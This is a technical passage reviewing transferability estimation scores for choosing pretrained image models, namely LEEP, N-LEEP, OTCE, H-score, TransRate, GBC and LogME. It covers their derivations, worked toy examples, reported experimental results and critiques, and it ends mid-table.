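If the heads under consideration include the classifier that LEEP constructs, LEEP cannot exceed the log-likelihood of the best head on the frozen features. This follows at once from the definition of the best head. Nguyen and colleagues also state a lower bound in terms of NCE, where $z_i$ is now the most probable source label:

$$\mathrm{LEEP} \ge \mathrm{NCE} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_i(z_i)$$

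The worked example contradicts it. The right-hand side is 0 + (ln 0.9 + ln 0.8)/2 = −0.16, which is higher than LEEP's −0.30.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which replaces the average of $\log \hat P(y_i\mid z_i)$ with NCE. Tran and colleagues proved that the two are equal for a table of hard counts, but LEEP uses the soft table. In the example, the relevant entry is 1 in the hard table and 0.85 in the soft one. If the soft table is used throughout, the right-hand side becomes ln 0.85 − 0.16 = −0.33 and the inequality holds. But the right-hand side then no longer contains NCE, so NCE does not bound LEEP from below in the way the paper claims.

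The upper bound has its own weakness as a basis for ranking models, because the gap between LEEP and the best head can vary from one model to another. In the example, doubling all the weights of the old head, including its constant terms, would raise the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.99 and 0.94, and LEEP from −0.30 to −0.07. This could not improve the fine-tuned model, because the features would be the same and fine-tuning discards the old head. *Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability* makes the general objection that two models with identical feature extractors but different heads get different scores.

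### The original tests of LEEP

Nguyen and colleagues used two source models, an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet and a 20-layer one pretrained on CIFAR-10. For each model, they made 200 target tasks from random subsets of 2 to 100 CIFAR-100 classes. They either trained a new head on frozen features or fine-tuned the whole network. LEEP's Pearson correlation with test accuracy was between 0.94 and 0.98, and NCE's correlations were within 0.001 of LEEP's. These correlations are hard to interpret because the number of classes affects both the scores and the accuracies.

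Tasks in another set each had five classes, with 50 training images per class. Other tasks had 15% of their labels flipped to a wrong class, or had two classes of unequal size and used the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) instead of accuracy. The table gives the correlations after full fine-tuning on tasks from CIFAR-100.

| Source | Target tasks | LEEP | NCE | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
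| ImageNet | 2–100 classes, all training images | 0.944 | 0.945 | 0.875 |
| ImageNet | 5 classes, 50 images each | 0.762 | 0.584 | −0.029 |
| ImageNet | The same, 15% wrong labels | 0.348 | 0.324 | 0.060 |
| ImageNet | 2 unequal classes | 0.565 | 0.503 | −0.069 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 classes, 50 images each | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.737 |

According to the paper's abstract, LEEP improves on the best competing score by up to 30% when transferring from ImageNet to CIFAR-100. The abstract doesn't identify the experiment, but the second row fits, since 0.762 is 30% higher than 0.584. That row isn't typical, because the median difference between the correlations of LEEP and NCE over all 23 experiments was only 0.02. The largest difference was with CNAPs, a method in which an auxiliary network adapts the source model to a new task by rescaling and shifting its internal outputs. There LEEP's correlation was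 0.591 and NCE's was 0.310.

LEEP may have an advantage with few images because NCE's hard labels spread 250 images thinly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If every image had a different source label, NCE would be 0 whatever the target labels were. Consistent with this explanation, the advantage disappears on the same kind of task when the source model has only the ten classes of CIFAR-10. But on tasks from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, LEEP's lead was larger with the CIFAR-10 model than with the ImageNet model, so the thin spread of labels cannot be the whole explanation.

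How LEEP compared with the H-score depended heavily on the source model. LEEP had the higher correlation in 16 of the 23 experiments. The H-score had the higher correlation in the other seven, often by a wide margin, and all seven used the CIFAR-10 model on small target datasets. With the ImageNet model, the H-score had no significant correlation in any of the 11 experiments on small datasets.

All 23 experiments rank target tasks for a given source model. Nguyen and colleagues tested source model selection only once, with nine ImageNet models and all of CIFAR-100. LEEP predicted the accuracy of retrained heads well and did better than NCE, the H-score and the models' ImageNet accuracies. None of the four predicted accuracy well after full fine-tuning. They suggest that fine-tuned performance depends on the network's size and architecture, which the scores don't take into account. Later researchers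 have mostly used LEEP in this setting, where the evidence for it was weakest.

### Models without a classification head

LEEP cannot score self-supervised models because its table needs source classes. These models learn from images without labels, for example by predicting how far an image has been rotated.

Li and colleagues replaced the missing classes with clusters of target examples. Their score, N-LEEP, first reduces the frozen features by principal component analysis, keeping enough of the directions with the largest variance to account for 80% of the total. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, a model that treats the data as a collection of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The number of clusters is five times the number of target classes, and the fitting does not use the labels. If $s$ is the reduced feature vector of image $x$, the mixture gives the probability that the image belongs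 to cluster $v$:

$$P(v\mid x) = \frac{\pi_v\,\mathcal N(s\mid\mu_v,\Sigma_v)}{\sum_{u}\pi_u\,\mathcal N(s\mid\mu_u,\Sigma_u)}$$

where $\pi_v$, $\mu_v$ and $\Sigma_v$ are the cluster's weight, centre and covariance. These probabilities take the place of $p_i(z)$, and the rest of the computation is the same as for LEEP.

Li and colleagues tested the scores on three pools of image models, with each model fully fine-tuned on four target datasets. The first pool was the 16 models from their comparison with brief fine-tuning. These models share an architecture but differ in pretraining, and many have no classification head. The second pool had 12 checkpoints saved at different stages of training on three labelled datasets, and the third had 13 models with different architectures. The table gives the average Kendall's tau.

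| Pool | N-LEEP | LEEP | Linear head, trained to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different pretraining | 0.76 | not applicable | 0.53 |
| Different stages | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Different architectures | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

N-LEEP had a higher tau than LEEP in both pools where LEEP applied. In the pool of different architectures, however, LEEP ranked the best model in its top three on three of the four datasets, while N-LEEP did so on only one. This contradicts Li and colleagues' statement that LEEP could not beat N-LEEP. They chose N-LEEP's settings after trying several on the first two pools, but found that the settings made little difference to its performance.

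The N-LEEP paper attributes the score's advantage to better calibration: source classifiers are often overconfident, whereas a mixture fitted to the target data gives more reliable probabilities. N-LEEP would also avoid the problem with the doubled weights, since it never uses the old head. But it also replaces the source classes with clusters of the target images, and the experiments do not separate the effect of this change from that of better calibration. The paper lists less computation as another advantage. In the pool of checkpoints, which included models with more than 8,000 source classes, the saving was about 0.1% of the computation in the one pass that both scores need.

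The reduction step can discard information that the task needs. In toy model B, the irrelevant second coordinate has 90% of the variance, so keeping 80% of the variance leaves only that coordinate. Examples 1 and 3 then have the same feature value but different labels, as do examples 2 and 4. No clustering can separate the examples in either pair, so N-LEEP is −0.69, the value for guessing. For model A, the reduction step keeps both coordinates, and one narrow cluster per example would give the maximum score of 0, even though a linear head does equally well on both models.

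### Matching examples from different datasets

LEEP does not use the source dataset. When that dataset is available, another way to pair source labels with target labels is to match similar examples. *OTCE* (Tan, Li and Huang, 2021) does this with optimal transport, which finds the way to move one set of points onto another with the smallest total distance. *OTCE* uses the squared distance between feature vectors, plus a small adjustment that speeds up the computation. The solution is a table $\pi_{ij}$ that gives the share of the total weight moved from source example $i$ to target example $j$.

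The table yields two quantities. The first is a domain distance, which measures how far apart the source and target images are in the model's features:

$$W_D = \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\|f(x_i^{s}) - f(x_j^{t})\|^2$$

where $f$ is the feature extractor. For the other, adding up $\pi_{ij}$ over all pairs with source label $z$ and target label $y$ gives a joint distribution $\hat P(y,z)$, whose conditional entropy $W_T$ measures the difference between the tasks. The score combines the two after standardising them:

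$$\mathrm{OTCE} = \lambda_1 \hat W_D + \lambda_2 \hat W_T + b$$

The best weights differ between domain pairs, so Tan and colleagues sample several auxiliary pairs of tasks from the same two domains, train a new head for each pair, measure its accuracy and fit $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $b$ by least squares. This requires some of the training that a transferability score is supposed to avoid.

The OTCE paper reports a correlation with accuracy that is on average 21% higher than that of earlier scores. The tests used DomainNet, which contains photographs, paintings and sketches of the same kinds of object, and Office31, which has images of office objects from three sources. OTCE had an advantage in this comparison because its weights were fitted to measured accuracies from the same domains, while NCE, LEEP and the H-score have no weights to fit.

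Later versions removed the auxiliary tasks. *Transferability Estimation for Semantic Segmentation Task* (2021) dropped the domain distance and kept only the negative conditional entropy (NCE), which made the score more practical but somewhat less accurate. In *Transferability-Guided Cross-Domain Cross-Task Transfer Learning* (2022), Tan, Zhang and colleagues proposed F-OTCE, which makes the same simplification for classification. Without the domain distance, the score is NCE computed on label pairs found by optimal transport, whereas Tran and colleagues had assumed the pairs were given.

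## Scores of class separation in feature space (2019–2022)

OTCE needs the source dataset and LEEP needs the source head. The H-score needs neither. It compares how far apart the average features of the target classes lie with how widely the features vary overall. Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, define it for a feature extractor $f$, inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ as

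$$H(f) = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\mathrm{cov}(f(X))^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid Y])\right)$$

They had first presented the score at a conference in 2019, the year before LEEP.

The first matrix is the covariance of all the feature vectors. The second is the covariance after replacing each vector with its class mean. Multiplying by the inverse of the first in effect rescales the features to variance 1 in every direction, and the trace then adds up the variance of the class means. The means of $C$ classes differ in at most $C-1$ independent directions, so the score lies between 0 and $C-1$.

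In the toy data, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) under both models. These means have variance 1 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second. The features as a whole have variances 1 and 1 under A, and 1 and 9 under B. The H-score is therefore 1/1 + 0/1 = 1 for A and 1/1 + 0/9 = 1 for B, the maximum for two classes.

### The information-theoretic argument

Bao and colleagues derive the score from a table that compares the joint distribution of inputs and labels with what it would be if they were independent:

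$$\tilde B_{y,x} = \frac{P(x,y)}{\sqrt{P(x)P(y)}} - \sqrt{P(x)P(y)}$$

Every entry of $\tilde B$ is 0 if the input contains no information about the label, so the sum of the squared entries, $\|\tilde B\|^2$, measures how strongly the input and label depend on each other. When all the entries are small, finding the best head for fixed features becomes a least-squares problem, and the lowest log loss increases with $\|\tilde B\|^2 - H(f)$, where $H(f)$ is the H-score. Since $\|\tilde B\|^2$ is the same for every model, a higher H-score means a lower loss.

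Small entries mean the label depends only weakly on the input, a strange assumption for image classification. In the toy data, $\|\tilde B\|^2$ is 1, the largest value possible with two classes. *PACTran* (2022) adds that the score's optimality depends on a least-squares objective, which people rarely use to train classifiers.

Bao and colleagues also prove that, for two classes with similar distributions, the H-score is proportional to the rate at which the error probability falls as the number of observations grows. But the proof concerns a test that assigns one label to many images known to belong to the same class, whereas an ordinary classifier has to label each image separately.

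In their first experiment, they trained classifiers for CIFAR-100 on features from several layers of a 50-layer ImageNet network. The log loss fell almost linearly as the H-score rose. They then compared H-scores with Taskonomy's measurements of transfer between eight tasks. For both object and scene recognition, the two methods ranked the same two source tasks first and second. They ranked the other six in nearly opposite orders, with rank correlations of −0.89 for objects and −0.71 for scenes. For example, a network trained to estimate depth had the third-highest H-score for objects but the worst measured transfer. The H-scores of these six sources for objects were all between 22.0 and 23.7, compared with 33.5 for the best source, so the differences may have been too small to rank them reliably.

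The H-score is still in use. *Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (2025) applies it to models that learn one task after another, partly because it needs no source data.

### When a linear change of the features should not matter

A and B get the same H-score because multiplying the features by any invertible matrix $M$ leaves the score unchanged. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features and $\Sigma_z$ that of the class means, then

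$$\mathrm{tr}\!\left((M\Sigma M^\top)^{-1} M\Sigma_z M^\top\right) = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_z\right)$$

Kernel-target alignment does change, from 0.71 for A to 0.11 for B.

The H-score doesn't change when the features undergo an invertible linear transformation. This is an advantage if the head will train to convergence on plenty of data with little or no regularization penalty, because such a head can undo the transformation.

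The H-score's insensitivity to feature scale is a disadvantage when something limits the size of the head's weights. If the first coordinate of model A shrank by a factor of 1,000, the H-score would still be 1, but the head would need a weight of 1,000 instead of 1. With a substantial weight penalty or early stopping, the head would learn almost nothing. Alignment, by contrast, would fall close to 0.

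### Too many features for the number of examples

A small dataset causes a more basic problem. For two classes, the H-score equals $R^2$, the share of the labels' variance that a linear regression on the features explains. A regression on $n-1$ or more independent features can fit any labels for $n$ examples exactly, so $R^2$ is 1 even if the features are random numbers. With $C$ classes the score is $C-1$ for the same reason. (The covariance matrix has no inverse in this case, and Bao and colleagues used a pseudo-inverse, which inverts it only in the directions where the examples vary.)

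This probably explains why the H-score performed so differently with the two source models in the original tests of LEEP. The small five-class target tasks had 250 images each, and the 18-layer ImageNet network produces 512 features per image, so all those tasks should have had an H-score of 4, apart from rounding errors. The 20-layer CIFAR-10 network produces only 64 features per image, and with that network the H-score often did better than LEEP.

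Having more examples than features reduces the inflation but does not remove it. If $d$ features were pure noise, their H-score would average about $(C-1)\,d/(n-1)$, although the true value would be 0.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the inflation on synthetic data with ten classes and 1,000 features, half of them noise. In small samples, the estimated H-score was about 75 times the score from a million examples, which they treated as the true value. The estimate could not have exceeded 9, so the true value was probably no more than about 0.12.

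### The shrinkage repair

Their remedy is to mix the sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma + \alpha\sigma I$$

Here $\sigma$ is the average variance of the features and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The mixture pulls every eigenvalue towards the average, so none is close to zero and the inverse is stable.

The covariance of the class means has to shrink as well. The total covariance is the sum of the covariance within classes and the covariance of the class means, $\hat\Sigma = \hat\Sigma_w + \hat\Sigma_z$. Multiplying both parts by $1-\alpha$ and adding $\alpha\sigma I$ to the part within classes keeps the sum correct, and the score becomes

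$$H_\alpha(f) = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_\alpha^{-1}(1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma_z\right)$$

To choose $\alpha$, Ibrahim and colleagues use a result of Ledoit and Wolf from 2004, which minimises the expected squared distance between $\Sigma_\alpha$ and the true covariance $\Sigma$. If $\sigma$ is known, this distance splits into two parts, because the sampling error averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\Sigma_\alpha-\Sigma\|^2 = (1-\alpha)^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\|^2 + \alpha^2\,\|\sigma I-\Sigma\|^2$$

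Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\|^2 + \|\sigma I-\Sigma\|^2}$$

In practice, Ibrahim and colleagues estimate $\alpha^*$ from the sample. The estimate is large when the sample is small and noisy, and the score moves back towards the original as the sample grows.

For two classes, the new score is the share of the label variation that ridge regression fits with a penalty proportional to the average variance. If $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, model A has an average variance of 1 and a score of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90, while model B has an average variance of 5 and a score of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. The new score, unlike the original, can therefore change when the features are transformed linearly. Ibrahim and colleagues' algorithm first scales every feature to variance 1, which makes A and B identical again,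 but rotating B's features by 45 degrees before this scaling would return its score to 0.64.

They tested target task selection on small tasks from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a 19-layer and a 50-layer network. The tasks had either five classes of 50 images each or two classes of unequal size. For every task, they tried 100 combinations of training settings. When they trained only the head, the original score's Pearson correlation with accuracy was between −0.29 and 0.17 across eight experimental setups. With shrinkage, it was between 0.67 and 0.89. LogME did about as well as the shrinkage version, and each had the highest correlation in four setups.

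When the upper layers of the 19-layer network were also trained, shrinkage raised the correlation from 0.17 to 0.73 on balanced tasks and from 0.03 to 0.49 on unbalanced ones. None of these experiments fine-tuned all the weights.

To rank nine image models as source models, Ibrahim and colleagues also had to reduce the dimension of each model's features, and they used a random linear projection to 128 dimensions. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

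| Target and trained layers | Original H-score | With shrinkage | Shrinkage and projection | N-LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, head only | −0.19 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, head only | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100, upper layers | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Shrinkage alone hardly helped here. The nine models' final features have between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions. With the 5,000 images used for CIFAR-100, features of pure noise would have an H-score of about 20 at the narrowest width and about 81 at the widest, so the original score is biased towards wide models regardless of their quality. The projection removes this difference in width. Ibrahim and colleagues do not report the original H-score after projection, so the table doesn't show whether shrinkage was still necessary.

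Their experiments on graph networks, which predicted whether users of the streaming service Twitch broadcast adult content, are consistent with the same explanation. These networks had about half as many features as training examples, and the original H-score had a positive correlation in all 12 settings for target task selection. The revised score, again with random projection, had a higher correlation in ten of them, though usually only modestly.

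### TransRate: counting the bits that a class label saves

The H-score depends only on class means and the overall covariance. TransRate, from *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation*, also takes into account how each class spreads out. Its starting point is the mutual information between the features $Z$ and the labels $Y$, which is the entropy of the features minus their entropy when the label is known:

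$$I(Z;Y) = h(Z) - h(Z\mid Y)$$

Mutual information is very hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions, so TransRate replaces each entropy with a coding rate. This is roughly the amount of information needed to store a feature vector with a mean squared error of $\epsilon$ per dimension. A quantity with variance $s$ takes about $\tfrac12\log(s/\epsilon)$ when $s$ is much larger than $\epsilon$, and nothing when $s$ is 0. The formula $\tfrac12\log(1+s/\epsilon)$ covers both cases. Adding it up over all directions gives

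$$R(S) = \tfrac12\log\det\!\left(I + \tfrac1\epsilon S\right)$$

where $S$ is the covariance of the features. If $S_c$ is the corresponding matrix for the $n_c$ examples of class $c$, TransRate is the average saving from knowing the class:

$$\mathrm{TrR} = R(S) - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n} R(S_c)$$

The score is high when the features vary widely overall but little within each class. The paper proves that the true mutual information between the features and the labels, minus the entropy of the labels, is an approximate upper bound on the log-likelihood of the best head on frozen features. The proof does not cover the coding-rate formula that replaces the mutual information in practice.

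The replacement has a serious flaw with two classes. Knowing an example's class also gives the class mean, so $S_c$ should measure variation around that mean, but the published code subtracts only the overall mean. Two classes of equal size then have means $m$ and $-m$, which add the same matrix $mm^\top$ to each $S_c$. If the classes also have the same spread, $S_c$ equals $S$ for both and TransRate is 0, however far apart the classes are.

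This happens with both toy models. Their features determine the label, so the mutual information is ln 2 = 0.69, yet TransRate is 0. A linear head classifies all four examples correctly, although the TransRate paper claims that no classifier can do better than chance when the score is at this minimum. With three or more classes, the class means cannot all be opposite one another, and the score depends on the distance between them.

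Subtracting each class's own mean would give about 3.6 for A and 2.8 for B, with the paper's usual scaling and $\epsilon$ = 0.0001. Both values are far above 0.69, the maximum mutual information with two classes. The corrected formula could still help rank models, but it would not estimate mutual information.

### How TransRate did in tests

The paper presents TransRate as ten lines of code, but its experiments on source datasets and architectures used an extra step that the code leaves out. This step multiplies the covariance matrices by $(ZZ^\top)^{-1}UU^\top$, where $U$ contains the class means. When all classes have the same size, the trace of this matrix is the H-score up to a constant, so TransRate was partly an H-score in these two experiments. The extra step does not fix the problem with two classes, since it changes $S$ and $S_c$ in the same way.

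The table shows averages of the paper's weighted tau values after full fine-tuning. The first comparison used 18-layer networks pretrained on 10 or 11 source datasets, and the second used 13 ImageNet models with different architectures.

| Score | Source datasets, 12 targets | Architectures, 8 targets |
|---|---|---|
| TransRate | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| LogME | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| H-score | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| LEEP | 0.33 | 0.61 |
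| LFC | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| NCE | 0.23 | 0.50 |

The H-score did fairly well without correction. In the first comparison, every network had 512 features and the target datasets had thousands of images, so the inflation should have been smaller and similar for all the models.

A third experiment tested how well the scores predict how many pretrained layers to keep before training the rest from scratch. LEEP and NCE cannot be used here because they rely on the source head's predictions, which are the same whichever layers are kept. TransRate ranked all the candidate layers correctly in nine of 15 cases, while LFC, the best of the other scores, did so in three. Most cases had only four candidates, for which a random order would be correct one time in 24.

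TransRate did much worse in the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues ran. On their eight sets of small target tasks with a trained head, its Pearson correlations were between −0.02 and 0.56, always lower than those of the H-score with shrinkage. Its correlation was also not significant when they ranked the nine image models. Those datasets were much smaller, and the covariance matrices of high-dimensional features are hard to estimate from a few dozen images per class.

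### GBC: the overlap between classes

*Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability* proposes a more direct measure of separation, the Gaussian Bhattacharyya coefficient (GBC). The Bhattacharyya coefficient of two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$\mathrm{BC}(p,q) = \int\sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}\,dx$$

It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they never overlap. To avoid computing the integral, GBC fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. If the means are $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$, the covariances are $\Sigma_i$ and $\Sigma_j$, and $\bar\Sigma$ is the average of the two covariances, then $\mathrm{BC} = e^{-D}$, where

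$$D = \tfrac18(\mu_i-\mu_j)^\top\bar\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_i-\mu_j) + \tfrac12\ln\frac{|\bar\Sigma|}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_i||\Sigma_j|}}$$

The first term grows as the means move apart, and the second grows as the shapes of the classes become more different. The score is the negative sum over all pairs of different classes:

$$\mathrm{GBC} = -\sum_{i\ne j}\mathrm{BC}(i,j)$$

If two one-dimensional classes have variance 1 and means 2 apart, $D$ is 4/8 = 0.5 and the overlap is $e^{-0.5}$ = 0.61. If the means are 4 apart, $D$ is 16/8 = 2 and the overlap is $e^{-2}$ = 0.14. The sum includes each pair in both orders, so GBC is −1.21 in the first case and −0.27 in the second.

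The overlap also limits the error of the best possible classifier on frozen features. For two equally common classes, this error is half the integral of the smaller of $p$ and $q$. The smaller of the two is never more than $\sqrt{pq}$, so the error is at most BC/2. In the example, the bounds are 30% and 7%, while the true errors are 16% and 2%. The guarantee requires the classes to be Gaussian and, as the GBC paper acknowledges, does not extend to full fine-tuning.

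Real features have too many dimensions for this calculation, so GBC first reduces them to 64 dimensions by principal component analysis. In image classification it also uses spherical Gaussians, each with a single variance for all directions. On the toy data, full covariances give the two classes no overlap under either model, because the first coordinate does not vary within a class. If the spherical variance is the average over the two coordinates, it is 1 for model A and 9 for model B, which gives overlaps of 0.61 and 0.95. With full covariances GBC would be unaffected by linear changes, like the H-score, but the spherical version penalises irrelevant variance much as alignment does.

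The first experiment ranked nine ImageNet architectures for each of eight target datasets after full fine-tuning. The average weighted tau was 0.47 for GBC, 0.39 for LEEP, 0.22 for the H-score and 0.15 for LogME. GBC's lead over LEEP comes from one dataset of flower photographs, where GBC's tau was 0.23 and LEEP's was −0.46. LEEP did better on five of the other seven datasets, and both scores average 0.51 over those seven. All the models used the same learning rate for fine-tuning, so some may not have reached their best accuracy.

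The evidence from image segmentation is stronger. The experiment covered 17 datasets, including street scenes, aerial photographs and underwater images, with one source model trained on each. For a fixed target dataset, GBC ranked the best source model first in 11 of 17 cases and LogME in 10, although LogME had the higher average weighted tau (0.63 versus 0.59). For a fixed source model, GBC ranked the best target first in 13 of 17 cases, LEEP in 4 and LogME in none.

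Agostinelli and colleagues later ran a much larger comparison and also found that GBC ranked target tasks best, although the number of classes alone predicted accuracy well on those tasks. N-LEEP did best for choosing among architectures.

### How much depends on the Gaussian assumption

GBC fits a Gaussian to each class, which can overstate the overlap between classes, although the GBC paper does not claim that real classes are Gaussian. Suppose half of one class lies around −4 and half around 4, the other class lies around 0, and each of the three clusters has variance 1. The true overlap between the classes is about 0.19. A Gaussian fitted to the first class has mean 0 and variance 17, so the formula gives an overlap of 0.68. A class such as "dog" could easily have this structure if the pretrained features separate breeds.

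In the paper's only experiment on this point, which used CIFAR-10 and the nine architectures, spherical Gaussians ranked the models better than two more flexible kinds did. Too little data is unlikely to be the reason, since CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, plenty for estimating a full covariance matrix in 64 dimensions. GBC's success on this dataset therefore probably does not come from describing the classes accurately. A crude comparison of the distance between classes with their average spread seems to predict fine-tuned accuracy better than the more flexible Gaussians do, though one target dataset and nine models are weak evidence.

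In segmentation, however, Gaussians with a separate variance for each direction did better than spherical ones. The paper attributes this to the far larger number of observations, since every pixel counts as an example. The best kind of Gaussian therefore depends on the task, and someone with a new dataset has no fine-tuned accuracies to choose it by.

Other measures of separation do not depend on the classes having a particular shape. The survey *Which Model to Transfer?* (2024) describes one, CLID, based on how well an example's nearest neighbours in feature space predict its group. In the example with three clusters, nearly all of a point's neighbours would belong to its own class, so a nearest-neighbour measure would correctly give the classes a high separation score.

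## LogME and the Bayesian evidence of a linear head (2021–2022)

The original H-score fails on small datasets because a linear head with more features than examples can usually fit any labels exactly. Kaichao You and colleagues designed LogME, short for logarithm of maximum evidence, to avoid this problem. LogME computes how probable the observed labels are when averaged over all possible heads, rather than finding the best head. It needs only features and targets, so it also works for self-supervised models and numerical targets.

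They also tried training a head for each model and comparing the heads' accuracies. On Caltech, with ten models and a tuned weight penalty, head accuracy was a much worse predictor of fine-tuned accuracy than LogME. Trying more penalty values sometimes made the prediction worse, which they attribute to overfitting. Training one head with a single fixed penalty took three times as long as computing LogME.

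### The evidence and its terms

Let $F$ be the table of frozen features, with $n$ rows for the examples and $D$ columns for the features, and let $y$ contain one number for each example. LogME assumes that a linear head with weights $w$ produced these numbers, with some noise:

$$w \sim \mathcal N(0,\ \alpha^{-1}I), \qquad y_i \sim \mathcal N(w\cdot f_i,\ \beta^{-1})$$

The precision $\alpha$ is the inverse of the variance of the weights before any labels are known. A large $\alpha$ means that the weights are probably small. The precision $\beta$ is the inverse of the noise variance. The evidence is the probability density of the labels, averaged over the prior:

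$$p(y\mid F,\alpha,\beta) = \int p(w\mid\alpha)\,p(y\mid F,w,\beta)\,dw$$

A model with many varied features can produce almost any pattern of labels for some choice of weights. It therefore spreads its probability over all these patterns, and the observed one gets only a small share.

Both distributions are Gaussian, so the integral has an exact solution. Completing the square separates the part of the exponent that depends on $w$:

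$$\beta\|Fw-y\|^2 + \alpha\|w\|^2 = \beta\|Fm-y\|^2 + \alpha\|m\|^2 + (w-m)^\top A\,(w-m)$$

$$A = \alpha I + \beta F^\top F, \qquad m = \beta A^{-1}F^\top y$$

Here $m$ is the solution of ridge regression with a penalty of $\alpha/\beta$. Integrating the last term over $w$ gives a factor proportional to $|A|^{-1/2}$, and the log evidence is

$$\mathcal L = \frac n2\log\frac{\beta}{2\pi} - \frac\beta2\|Fm-y\|^2 - \frac\alpha2\|m\|^2 + \frac D2\log\alpha - \frac12\log|A|$$

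The first two terms measure the fit. A high $\beta$ raises the first term, but it also makes every error in the second more expensive. The third term penalises large weights. The last two are easier to understand together:

$$\frac D2\log\alpha - \frac12\log|A| = -\frac12\sum_i\log\!\left(1+\frac{\beta\mu_i}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of $F^\top F$, whose nonzero values are also those of the kernel matrix. This sum is a penalty for flexibility. Each direction in which the features vary adds to the penalty, whether or not it helps to predict the labels.

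LogME is $\mathcal L/n$ at the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make it largest.

### Choosing the two precisions

Changing $\alpha$ or $\beta$ also changes $m$, so You and colleagues alternate between computing $m$ and updating the precisions, a method from the 1980s. They start from $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and use

$$\gamma = \sum_i\frac{\beta\mu_i}{\alpha+\beta\mu_i}, \qquad \alpha\leftarrow\frac{\gamma}{\|m\|^2}, \qquad \beta\leftarrow\frac{n-\gamma}{\|Fm-y\|^2}$$

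Each term of $\gamma$ is the fraction of the labels' component along one eigenvector that ridge regression fits, so $\gamma$ is roughly the number of weights that the data determine. The first update matches the prior variance to the size of the fitted weights, and the second matches the noise variance to the remaining error.

In a small example, six data points have a single feature with values 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 and targets 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1. The feature equals the target for every point but the last. Then $F^\top F = 6$ and $F^\top y = 4$. With both precisions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set to 1, $A$ is 7, the weight is 4/7 = 0.571 and the squared error is 3.39. The log evidence is −5.51 − 1.69 − 0.16 − 0.97 = −8.34, or −1.39 per point. Since $\gamma$ is 6/7, the first update gives $\alpha$ = 0.857/0.327 = 2.63 and $\beta$ = 5.143/3.388 = 1.52.

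| Stage | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Weight | Log evidence per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0.571 | −1.391 |
| After one update | 2.63 | 1.52 | 0.518 | −1.332 |
| Limit | 3 | 1.5 | 0.500 | −1.332 |

One update brings the score within 0.001 of its final value, although $\alpha$ is still some way from 3. In You and colleagues' experiments, the updates converged in at most three rounds.

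Suppose another model has six features, each equal to 1 for a different example and 0 for the other five. A head whose weights are the six targets fits the data perfectly. But the model's LogME is −1.419, which is lower than the −1.332 of the single imperfect feature and the same as a model with no features would get.

The updates do not always converge to finite values. With a single feature, $\alpha$ grows without limit if the labels' squared length along the feature is no greater than their average squared length along the directions perpendicular to it. The weight then shrinks to zero, and the score approaches the value it would have with no features. In the worked example, the labels' squared length is 2.67 along the feature and averages 0.67 along the other five directions, so $\alpha$ stays finite.

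The opposite problem arises when the features fit the labels exactly even though there are fewer features than examples. The error can then go to zero, so $\beta$ and the score grow without limit. This happens with both toy models, but at any large value of $\beta$ model A's log evidence is 0.27 per example higher than model B's. The difference comes from the flexibility penalty, where the irrelevant coordinate has an eigenvalue of 36 in B and 4 in A. LogME therefore penalises irrelevant variance, much as alignment does. Multiplying all the features by the same constant does not change the score, because $\alpha$ can adjust.

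### Several classes, and the computing cost

For a task with $K$ classes, LogME makes $K$ columns of targets, each with a 1 for the examples in its class and a 0 for the rest. *Transferability Metrics for Object Detection* (2023) describes the method as computing a score for each of these binary variables and averaging the $K$ scores. LogME handles targets with several numbers, such as a horizontal and a vertical position, in the same way.

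A direct implementation would invert a $D \times D$ matrix in every round for every class, at a cost of order $KD^3 + nKD^2$. You and colleagues instead decompose $F^\top F$ once, as $V\,\mathrm{diag}(\mu)\,V^\top$, and compute

$$m = \beta\,V\Lambda^{-1}V^\top F^\top y, \qquad \Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(\alpha+\beta\mu_i)$$

from right to left. Only $\Lambda$ changes between rounds, and every step multiplies a matrix by a vector. The total cost falls to the order of $D^3 + nD^2 + KD^2 + nKD$. With 1,000 features, 10,000 examples and 1,000 classes, that is about 500 times fewer operations, and You and colleagues put the reduction in running time at around a hundredfold. In their test on aircraft photographs, LogME used 53 MB of memory, compared with 6.3 GB for fine-tuning.

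### The original vision experiments

Kaichao You and colleagues fully fine-tuned ten ImageNet-pretrained models on nine image datasets. The models were three ResNets, three DenseNets, two Inception networks and two small networks designed for phones. The table gives the weighted tau for each dataset.

| Dataset | LEEP | NCE | LogME |
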